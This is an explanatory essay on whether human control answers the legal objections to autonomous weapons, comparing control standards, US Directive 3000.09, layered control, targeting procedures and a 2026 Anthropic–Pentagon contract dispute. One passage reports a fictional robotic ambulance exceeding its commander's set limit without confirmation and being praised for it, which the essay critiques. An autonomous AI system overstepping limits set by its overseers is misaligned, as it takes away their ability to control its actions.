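# Human control as a legal defence of autonomous weapons, and where it may fall short

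## Autonomous weapons and the two legal objections to them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Mines were early, crude examples. Newer ones include guns that defend warships against missiles, and small aircraft that circle over an area until their sensors find a target. Since 2014 governments have debated whether such weapons need their own rules, mainly among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. In November 2026, Anews reported, those parties gave their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) two more years to work on an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding.

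Critics raise two legal objections to autonomous weapons. They argue that nobody can use these weapons in line with the laws of war, and that nobody would be held responsible for the unlawful harm they did. Many defenders of the weapons reply that people will remain in control of them.

### What happens after activation

In July 2024 the GGE was considering a working description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The British campaign group Article 36 reproduced the description, with remarks, in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024). It covers any weapon that "after activation, can select and engage a target" without further intervention by an operator. Engaging a target means applying force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition.

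Under this definition, the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, because its sensors determine this later. A missile crew that picks out one radar station and fires at it knows all three. Most of the legal argument rests on this difference, which applies to simple devices as well as sophisticated ones. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence, while a weapon that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen, does not count as one. Neither does software that only advises a human decision-maker. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, but the GGE's 2024 text left them out.

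The weapon has no chosen target, only a target profile, which is the set of sensor characteristics it uses to identify a target. A profile might combine the shape of a type of military vehicle with its infrared or radar signature, speed and direction of travel. The weapon strikes when something in its surroundings matches the profile. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, says that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, rather than the user.

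A profile can fail in two ways. First, objects other than the intended target may share the measured characteristics. The campaign group Article 36 warned governments in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) that a weapon that looks for the engine heat of a combat vehicle could also find a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. Second, even when the sensors work perfectly, an object's legal status can change while its shape and heat stay the same. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target during the journey, but may be a civilian object again the next day.

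Armed forces have so far avoided much of this trouble by limiting how they use these weapons. The ICRC finds that militaries typically aim the weapons at missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present, and that a human operator supervises almost all of the weapons in real time. It also sees militaries relaxing these limits as they develop swarms and more offensive systems.

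### In, on and off the loop

Writers often sort weapons by the part a person plays in the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a person in the loop, someone must approve each strike. One example is the Reaper, an armed drone that British crews flew by remote control over Afghanistan. The flight crew had to command every weapon release, according to a 2012 parliamentary answer that appears in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). By then, British Reapers had released 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs. Such drones are not autonomous weapons, although public discussion often confuses the two. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, point out that drones have relatively little automation and that a person controls any use of their weapons at all times.

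When a person is on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but the person watches and can cancel or suspend the attack. Militaries have used supervised defences of this kind for years. One example is Phalanx, a gun system that protects ships against incoming missiles.

When humans are off the loop, no one approves or supervises the weapon's actions after activation. One example is the SMArt 155, an artillery shell with its own sensors. A commander positions the search area shortly before launch. The shell then looks for an object that matches its stored parameters, homes in on the first one it detects and explodes. The commander has no say in what it hits during this short interval.

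Real weapons do not always stay in one place on this scale. In *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako finds that weapons such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 make the distinction between supervised and full autonomy less clear. Both are loitering munitions, which stay in the air over an area and attack when they detect what they are looking for.

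### The legal duties and the people who bear them

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed conflict is fought. The duties that matter most here are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

The principle of distinction, in Articles 48 and 51, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. This is difficult largely because a person or object can quickly pass from one class to the other. Civilians lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances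 at the time. Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker cannot limit.

The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 forbids an attack if the attacker should expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could expect at the time, and a strike that kills civilians does not automatically fail it. The rule sets no fixed ratio between civilian lives and military advantage, so somebody has to weigh them in each case.

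Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions before and during an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and warn civilians who may be affected if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. According to the ICRC, a commander cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that the autonomous weapon left no time for it if another available weapon would have allowed it.

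The remaining duty, the weapons review, applies long before any battle. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers assess the weapon in its normal or expected use, so they need to be able to predict what it will do. The ICRC holds that the state must review the weapon again if its software later changes how it selects targets.

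All of these duties fall on people, or on states that act through people. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the lawyer Marco Sassòli told an expert meeting in 2014 that this law addresses only human beings. Richard Moyes of the organisation Article 36 quoted him in a briefing for CCW delegates and concluded that a machine neither applies the law nor breaks it (Article 36, 2016). A weapon that strikes objects showing a certain heat pattern carries out a process, and a commander has to judge beforehand whether using that process would be lawful. The American military's Law of War Manual also places the obligations on people. In 2019 the GGE affirmed that human judgement is essential to the lawful use of autonomous weapons.

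The disagreement begins with when the person must judge and what they must judge. The ICRC considers each time the weapon engages something to be an attack, which begins at activation because no human can assess it later. The commander must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that others define the start and extent of an "attack" differently. The definition matters because, if one attack could cover a whole region for a week, a commander could formally satisfy the law with a single judgement at the start that settled almost nothing about any particular strike.

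### The compliance objection and the accountability objection

Critics make the compliance objection in two versions, which need different answers. One is that the machine is not good enough. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), argues that telling a fighter from a civilian often depends on subtle cues such as tone of voice and body language, which people read because they can identify with other people. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and another about to shoulder one. The two movements could look alike to a sensor.

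The second version is a claim about what the treaty means. If the law requires a person to judge each attack, and the weapon selects its target after everyone has stopped judging, then nobody has done what the law requires, even if the weapon hits only tanks. Article 36 said expressly that its argument did not rest on claims about technical capacity. An engineer could in principle answer the first version with test results, but not this one.

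Defenders have replied to both objections. In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argued that supporters of a ban underestimate how far existing law will control the use of autonomous weapons. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog that reaches a more permissive conclusion than the ICRC's own position, holds that attackers may in some circumstances meet their duties by relying on such a weapon. On this account, the person who sets the process and chooses to launch it has made the judgement. The British Ministry of Defence had gone further in a 2011 doctrine note. It considered that an unmanned aircraft could fire based on its own sensors and that this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system appropriately assessed the legal principles, though it admitted that distinction and proportionality would be particularly hard for a machine.

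The note is open to the objection that the law addresses people, since it has the system assess principles that bind them. The blog post's argument is harder to dismiss. The stronger version of the critics' objection is inferred from the structure of the Protocol, and the campaign group Article 36 itself conceded in 2013 that the existing rules neither explicitly prohibit such weapons nor explicitly require meaningful human control of every attack. The dispute is therefore about whether a person's judgement at activation, which covers a class of possible strikes, can be specific enough to count as the judgement that Articles 51 and 57 require. That will depend on the weapon and the place. It may well be specific enough for a shell that searches a small patch of empty ground for a few moments.

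The accountability objection is that autonomous weapons will sometimes cause unlawful results for which no person can properly be held responsible. Such cases are known as accountability gaps. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue by elimination. Punishing the machine is pointless, they say, because it can neither suffer nor be deterred, and it cannot have a guilty state of mind. The operator did not choose the strike, and the commander, in most cases, could neither have prevented the machine's act nor punished it. Mako also considers the programmers, their employer and the state that approved the weapon, and finds an obstacle to holding each responsible. The size of the gap depends largely on mens rea, the state of mind that a crime requires, and on what a state owes for the acts of its forces.

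The objection about responsibility applies only where the result of an attack was unlawful. Lawful attacks with ordinary weapons also kill civilians, and nobody commits a crime in those cases. Either objection can hold without the other. A commander who knowingly sends an unreliable weapon over a crowded market breaks the law and is clearly to blame. Conversely, a weapon might pass its review and perform well for years, then fail in a way that no individual could have foreseen.

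### How "meaningful human control" entered the debate

The phrase "meaningful human control", which came to stand for an answer to both objections, began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". The campaign group Article 36 welcomed the promise but observed that the 2011 doctrine note suggested otherwise. It argued that a promise of human control alone excludes almost nothing, because someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission. Its paper called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with adequate information, a positive human action and accountability as minimum requirements. The group published the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to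 Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

The word "meaningful" was there to rule out empty forms of control. In its memorandum to CCW delegates that November, Article 36 gave the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but controls nothing important. The group deliberately left the content of the standard open. Heather Roff, who developed the idea with Moyes from 2014, recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that he privately called it a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table.

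Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted at least nine states that mentioned human control at the CCW's expert meeting in 2014 and at least 27 a year later. The two organisations argued that if the law requires meaningful human control, weapons that select targets without it must be banned. They also expected the requirement to close the accountability gap, because a commander who chooses when a weapon fires on a target can be liable for that choice.

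Others adopted the language without drawing that conclusion. The United States preferred its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Roff argued that the two standards are equivalent because both place the duties on people. She also insisted that control had always meant processes and rules that people set up, never a person firing each shot, so some highly autonomous weapons could satisfy it. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) observed that people were using "meaningful human control" without the ending "over individual attacks", which left unclear whether they wanted control of the weapon, of its critical functions or of each attack. By 2016, speakers who agreed on the words could already mean quite different things by them.

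### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a commander launches ten loitering munitions with a target profile for armoured vehicles. They are to search 10 square kilometres for 40 minutes. While they are in the air, a column of fleeing civilians enters the area.

At launch the commander has chosen a type of object, an area and a period, but no particular vehicle. The civilians may be harmed in two ways. If some of them are travelling in lorries or on tractors, a munition may match one of these to its target profile and strike it. In a close parallel that the ICRC describes, utility trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger a weapon meant for similar trucks that soldiers have taken over. Or a munition may correctly find an enemy armoured vehicle just as the civilian column passes beside it. The target is then military, but the expected harm to civilians may have become excessive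 since the launch.

Whether the commander acted lawfully depends partly on what was foreseeable. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if someone activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, so a known escape route through the area would count heavily against the launch. If nothing suggested that civilians would come, the attack may have been lawful when it began. The duty to cancel or suspend it would then matter most, but the case does not specify whether anyone can see the column or recall the munitions.

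Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a lorry and kills the people in it. A critic who raises the compliance objection will say that nobody judged whether that lorry was a lawful target. A defender will answer that the commander judged the whole operation, including the chance of such an error. If the strike was unlawful, the accountability objection also arises, because the commander never selected the lorry and the programmer who wrote the target profile may never have heard of the area.

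## The standards of human control that advocates propose

Advocates of human control disagree about who must decide, how much that person must know, and whether anyone must be able to stop the weapon after launch. The commander who launches the ten loitering munitions would meet some of their standards and fail others.

### Horowitz and Scharre's three components

Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy. A soldier who storms a building may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows only what sensors and computers report, and a computer then steers the missile. A pilot who bombs a fixed site may have played no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff officers and commanders did so beforehand. At least 30 countries also have supervised defences like Phalanx.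 People control the weapon in all these cases, Horowitz and Scharre argued, though in different ways. They drew three components of meaningful human control from what the cases have in common:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
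3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

The first two components serve accountability. Someone who consciously decided to use a weapon, and knew enough to judge whether this was lawful, can be held accountable for the decision. That person need not know everything: if one officer chooses the target and another releases the bomb, each is accountable for their own part. The third component addresses the worry that an autonomous weapon may comply with the law when it works but do great harm when it fails, since a faulty one could attack many wrong targets.

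In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns against autonomous weapons, had already proposed a stricter standard. It asked for a commander with full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate about the target, and a means of quickly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the catapult, and that a rock can't be called back once thrown. In their view, the standard would outlaw even the sling, so it can't be used to explain what is new about autonomy.

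This is a good argument against requiring that all weapons be recallable, but it is weaker for the weapons in dispute. A person who throws a rock has chosen where it should land, whereas a loitering munition may search for a target for 40 minutes. Horowitz and Scharre hold that people control even weapons they cannot recall if training has taught them how the weapon behaves in a given environment and what its limits are. Control of such a weapon therefore depends heavily on the third component, especially on whether the weapon was tested in conditions like those where the commander uses it.

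Horowitz and Scharre left open whether people must exercise control at the level of the rules of engagement for a whole operation, the order for a particular attack, or the design of the weapon. The campaign group Article 36 had called for control over each individual attack, while accepting that one attack may include several targets.

### The United States standard

The United States has had its own standard, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. Scharre led the working group that drafted it, according to the think tank that published his commentary on its 2023 revision (Scharre 2023). Horowitz was the official who explained that revision to reporters when the Pentagon issued it in January 2023 (DefenseScoop 2023). Given their roles, it is unsurprising that the directive and the three components resemble each other.

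The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that a person has selected. It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate, but it sets more specific requirements for the weapon. Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input from the operator. Its interface must make clear which actions the weapon will perform and give trained operators clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

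The directive also requires a senior review, in which two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environments are substantially different. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

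The directive therefore does not ban any class of autonomous weapon. It sets conditions and names the officials who must decide whether a weapon meets them. The 2023 revision did not change this. Breaking Defense (2023) found that the revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a new working group to guide officials through the review, but set no major new limits. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published by the department's own news service, also reported that the core was unchanged.

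Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Researchers at the Congressional Research Service had written in 2019 that they knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch recounts that when campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the review had ever stopped or changed a weapon.

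#### Why "judgment" and not "control"

In a paper of August 2018, the United States explained why it refers to "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force rather than human "control". It argued that "control" can suggest that somebody must steer the weapon or be able to stop it in flight, a standard that many ordinary missiles would not meet. Human judgment, in its view, means a broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. This does not require manual control, and a commander can finish exercising judgment before the launch. The United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

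A commander can exercise judgment over a weapon without keeping control of it, although Roff treated the two standards as equivalent. For example, a commander may judge a launch carefully but be unable to recall the munitions when civilians enter the area. The directive narrows this difference by limiting the weapon to an intended time and area, but it does not require that someone be able to recall every weapon. The GGE has since used both words in a single phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

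#### The directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that tells agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reported that the memorandum also orders an update of the autonomous weapons directive. No new version appears to have been published by late October. In the meantime, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

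*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports on an April 2026 revision of the US military's targeting doctrine seen by Bloomberg. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop who initiates actions. It also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

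That assurance goes further than Directive 3000.09, which permits weapons without a human in the loop if the required officials approve them. The assurance describes current practice, which the Pentagon could change without violating the directive.

Any standard that relies on testing and monitoring also needs staff to carry them out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials building ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said its requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps to teach those principles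 had filled three of its ten posts. These findings do not establish a breach of Directive 3000.09, because the survey is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo rather than from the directive. But the directive also requires monitoring, and the findings give a reason to ask who will do it.

### Control in layers, and command by intent

Australia took a different view in a 2019 working paper to the GGE on its "system of control", which involves more than the person nearest to the weapon. In its account, control builds up through design, legal review, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures, and continues with an evaluation after the attack, so no single decision has to provide all of it.

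This realistically describes how a modern military works, and several checks will catch errors that one would miss. But the early checks concern types of weapon and situation. A tester can establish how often a munition misidentifies a lorry as an armoured vehicle, but cannot know that refugees will take a particular road next spring. Somebody closer to the attack still has to make that judgement. Spreading control over many people also makes it harder to assign blame when each did an acceptable job but the result was unlawful.

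Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to drop the word "control". They build on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states the purpose of a mission, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Under meaningful human command, the subordinate may be a machine. The phrase comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who had in mind instructions that a commander gives a weapon in advance, much as patients leave instructions for their future medical care.

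Hepworth and colleagues object that constant human supervision needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam, and that it slows the machine down, when speed is a large part of why militaries want autonomy. They also argue that there is no accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions leads up to every deployment. They would hold people to account through the established rules and structure of a military unit.

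Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the vehicle exceeded a limit to serve the commander's wider intent.

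An ambulance that loses contact may well be right to continue if it infers that its commander's purpose justifies doing so. The same behaviour would be alarming in a munition whose commander had told it to ask before searching a second area, because it would attack somewhere the commander had not assessed. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot finish within the intended limits to stop or obtain further input. The two standards therefore require opposite actions when communications fail, which could happen often in a war against a capable enemy. The appeal to the unit is also incomplete, because criminal courts try individuals and someone must still show which member of the unit was at fault.

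The table sets the four standards side by side. The last column gives the objection that each one mainly addresses.

| Standard | Who decides | What they decide | When | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control (Horowitz and Scharre) | Operators and commanders, who may rely on others' decisions | Whether this use of the weapon is lawful, given the target, weapon and context | Before using the weapon, after earlier design, testing and training | Compliance and accountability |
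| Appropriate levels of human judgment (Department of Defense) | Senior officials, then commanders and operators | Whether to develop and field the weapon; then how, when, where and why to use it | Before development, before fielding, and at use | Mainly compliance |
| System of control (Australia) | Designers, reviewers, trainers, commanders and operators | Whether the weapon and its use pass the check at each stage | From design to the evaluation after an attack | Mainly compliance |
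| Meaningful human command (Hepworth and colleagues) | The commander | The purpose, the acceptable risk, the machine's limits and when it must report back | Before the mission, and during it if the machine can get through | Mainly accountability |

### Three views of what a control standard is for

People who use the same words about control may want it for different purposes. Some see it as a condition of lawful use. Horowitz and Scharre describe this view as treating control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can obey existing rules, without adding a new one. On this view, the law is the same whether a soldier strikes a blow or deploys a weapon that selects its own targets. A given weapon might therefore be under sufficient control at sea but not in a city.

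Others, including Human Rights Watch and IHRC, treat control as a test for what to ban. They hold that a weapon without meaningful human control should be illegal even if its users could comply with every existing rule. Some supporters, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, argue that the requirement was always implicit in the law and that nobody needed to state it when all force involved direct human control.

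Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem a separate requirement for human control would solve if a weapon already met the rules on distinction and proportionality. They find three possible problems in its supporters' writings. Nobody might be accountable when a lawful weapon malfunctions, people might give up moral decisions they ought to make themselves, and one failure might lead to a great many wrongful strikes. A supporter of a ban has to show that existing law handles at least one of these badly. Better testing could reduce malfunctions, but it would not address the concern about moral decisions.

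*Out of the loop*, by the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, holds that existing law suffices without a control standard. It distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. The paper argues that autonomy alone does not prevent a commander from directing a weapon at a military objective, so it gives no ground for prohibiting the whole class. Commanders must still not use a particular weapon where they cannot do so lawfully.

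In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban would be hard to apply because autonomy arrives in small steps, with no obvious point at which a weapon starts to count as autonomous. They also thought a ban might deprive armies of weapons that would spare civilians. They preferred that states develop common standards and practices under the laws of war.

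The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the most optimistic argument for this side, suggesting that machines might eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain of a target, and it does not act from fear or anger. If he is right, more civilians would die under a ban. But this is a prediction, and whether it holds would depend on the weapon and the battlefield. His argument also addresses only the objection that machines are not good enough, not the objection that the law requires a person's judgement.

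The first and third views are more similar than they appear. Schmitt and Thurnher require a commander to know enough about the weapon and the area to decide whether an attack would be lawful, and Horowitz and Scharre's second component requires roughly the same. They differ mainly over whether it helps to write this requirement down as a standard of control. The larger disagreement is between these two views and the view that a weapon should be banned even if its users could operate it lawfully.

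### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

A version of this division appeared in a 2026 contract dispute. Anthropic, an American AI developer, refused to let the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February statement that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but the department still insisted on being free to use the models for all lawful purposes.

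The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court. By October the company was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

Neither side said it wanted AI models to run fully autonomous weapons at that time. They disagreed about who should set the limit. A clause that permits all lawful uses leaves the matter to existing law, as the department interprets it. Anthropic's exclusion would have ruled out a whole class of weapon, whatever the department's lawyers concluded. Amodei's argument was still narrower than the usual case for a ban, because he objected to unreliable machines, and more reliable ones could in principle meet his objection.

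The June memorandum weakened the position of suppliers generally. It bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed, Constantin reported, and from altering them without prior approval, according to Chen (2026) in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*. A company that wants a limit on autonomous weapons must therefore get it into the contract at the start, because it is not allowed to enforce one later by switching off its product.

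### Is the phrase too vague to bind anyone?

Horowitz and Scharre themselves warned that "meaningful human control" could become a catchphrase that sounds good. States might appear to have settled something when they had only shifted the argument to what "meaningful" means. The same objection applies to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in that case the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate.

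In the case of the ten loitering munitions, the commander clearly fails the standard of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control because he or she lacks full awareness of the area. Directive 3000.09 would probably allow the launch if the weapon had passed its review and kept to the intended area and time. Whether the launch satisfies Horowitz and Scharre's components depends on what the commander knew. If reports had mentioned refugees on a nearby road, the commander may have lacked the information needed to ensure that the attack was lawful.

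The second component defines sufficient control as knowing enough to act lawfully, so on this point it restricts a commander about as much as the laws of war already do. The requirements on design, testing and training add more definite obligations, mainly for the people who build and buy the weapon.

Defenders of these standards usually reply that a standard must be flexible to suit both a ship's missile defence and an attack on a town. This is a fair objection to any fixed rule about how long a person must deliberate or how much they must see. The law of war also already relies on open terms, such as "excessive" in the proportionality rule, and commanders must still obey it. But the proportionality rule requires a comparison between civilian harm and military advantage, while "meaningful" and "appropriate" provide no similar test unless someone states what the control is supposed to achieve.

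The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a partial remedy in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She accepted that imprecision helps states to agree on a rule for a technology that is still changing, but she wanted a minimum standard for every interpretation. Under her proposal, human control may add to the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, but no interpretation of it may conflict with those duties or weaken them. A state could not, for example, excuse a disproportionate strike by pointing out that a person had approved it.

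Crootof's minimum standard would prevent states from using the phrase "meaningful human control" to lower existing protection, but it does not settle how much protection the phrase adds. To settle that, states would have to attach terms that an outsider could check, such as the longest time a weapon may search, the largest area it may cover, the kinds of target it may attack, and whether someone must be able to call it back.

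## Limits set before the weapon is activated

A commander who cannot recall a weapon can still control much of what it does by choosing where, when and against what to use it, as gunners and minelayers have long done. This is the strongest argument for human control, because control of this kind does not depend on a radio link or an operator's reflexes.

Four limits matter most. The target profile determines which kinds of object can trigger a strike. The search area and the duration determine how many objects the weapon will come across and how much can change after activation. The number of munitions caps the number of strikes, even if everything else goes wrong. The commander in the invented case has set all four limits. The ten munitions search for armoured vehicles within an area of 10 square kilometres for 40 minutes, and can make at most ten strikes.

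Critics accept part of this argument. The ICRC holds that commanders can assess every possible strike in advance only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings, because these limits reduce the number of possible outcomes. Critics and proponents disagree about whether such limits are enough by themselves.

### Wood's defence of weapons off the loop

The philosopher Wood (2026) defends even weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. He argues that people control such a weapon if they understand it well enough to foresee what it will do and can narrow the range of outcomes beforehand. His example is a thermostat. Someone who sets it to 72°F controls the temperature of the room, even though the heating switches itself on and off. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop",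 in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, people must be in the policy loop but need not be in the firing loop.

His main military example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm machine. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers have gone home but enemy tanks are still out. The hardware also sets limits, because a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.

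The commander can also adjust the target profile, for example by requiring several sensors to detect a match before the weapon strikes, or by requiring a higher level of confidence in the match. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, a commander might switch off the vibration sensor, because the weapon could otherwise fail to recognise any tanks. Where tanks and bulldozers mix, adding a camera would make sense. Each choice trades the risk of missing a target against the risk of striking the wrong thing.

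Wood thinks that requiring direct control over each attack would rule out too many weapons, including missile defences that have to fire without waiting for a person and perhaps ordinary munitions that scatter several warheads. If control had to continue until impact, he adds, anti-tank mines and long-range artillery would be just as objectionable.

This is persuasive as an account of control, but an attack can be under control in Wood's sense and still be unlawful. Wood says that a person who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls it, although the act is grossly negligent. By the same reasoning, a commander who knowingly sends the anti-tank weapon over a building site, where it kills a bulldozer driver, controls the weapon. That helps answer the accountability objection, because someone chose to take the risk. It does much less to answer the compliance objection, which concerns whether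 the commander was entitled to take it. Wood also assumes that users are competent and act in good faith.

Earlier treaties that set similar limits give Wood's argument some support. The ICRC traces such limits back to a 1907 convention that required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does not ban a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Those conditions restrict the number of strikes, the type of target and how long the weapon stays active, much as Wood proposes.

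Most states decided that fences and time limits had not made anti-personnel mines acceptable, and in 1997 they agreed to ban them, but not anti-vehicle mines. The precedent of mines is therefore better for autonomous weapons that target objects than for those that target people.

### From intelligence to activation

A single officer rarely sets all the limits. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, on whose work Wood draws, describes control as spread over the whole targeting process, through standing procedures, restrictions on deployment and rules about targets. The international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sets out how the process works in NATO when staff plan an attack in advance:

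1. Analysts discover possible targets, using sensors that must meet set standards of accuracy and timeliness.
2. They develop each one by collecting intelligence in a target folder and consulting legal advisers.
3. Other staff check the quality of the intelligence.
4. A board validates the target, which includes deciding whether it is a lawful military objective.
5. Staff nominate targets for the coming period, and the joint force commander approves a list in order of priority.
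6. Immediately before the strike, someone positively identifies the target, which means establishing with reasonable certainty that this particular person or object is a valid military objective.

When a target turns up unexpectedly, a small team may go through equivalent checks in quick succession.

Ekelhof's account fits the experience of pilots, who often have no part in choosing a fixed target. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot explains that a pilot may call off the attack if civilians appear, but must also fly the aircraft and watch for enemy missiles. The article concludes that people exercise the most meaningful control when they decide beforehand which targets to strike and under what conditions. A Tomahawk cruise missile can then carry out the strike from more than 1,000 miles away.

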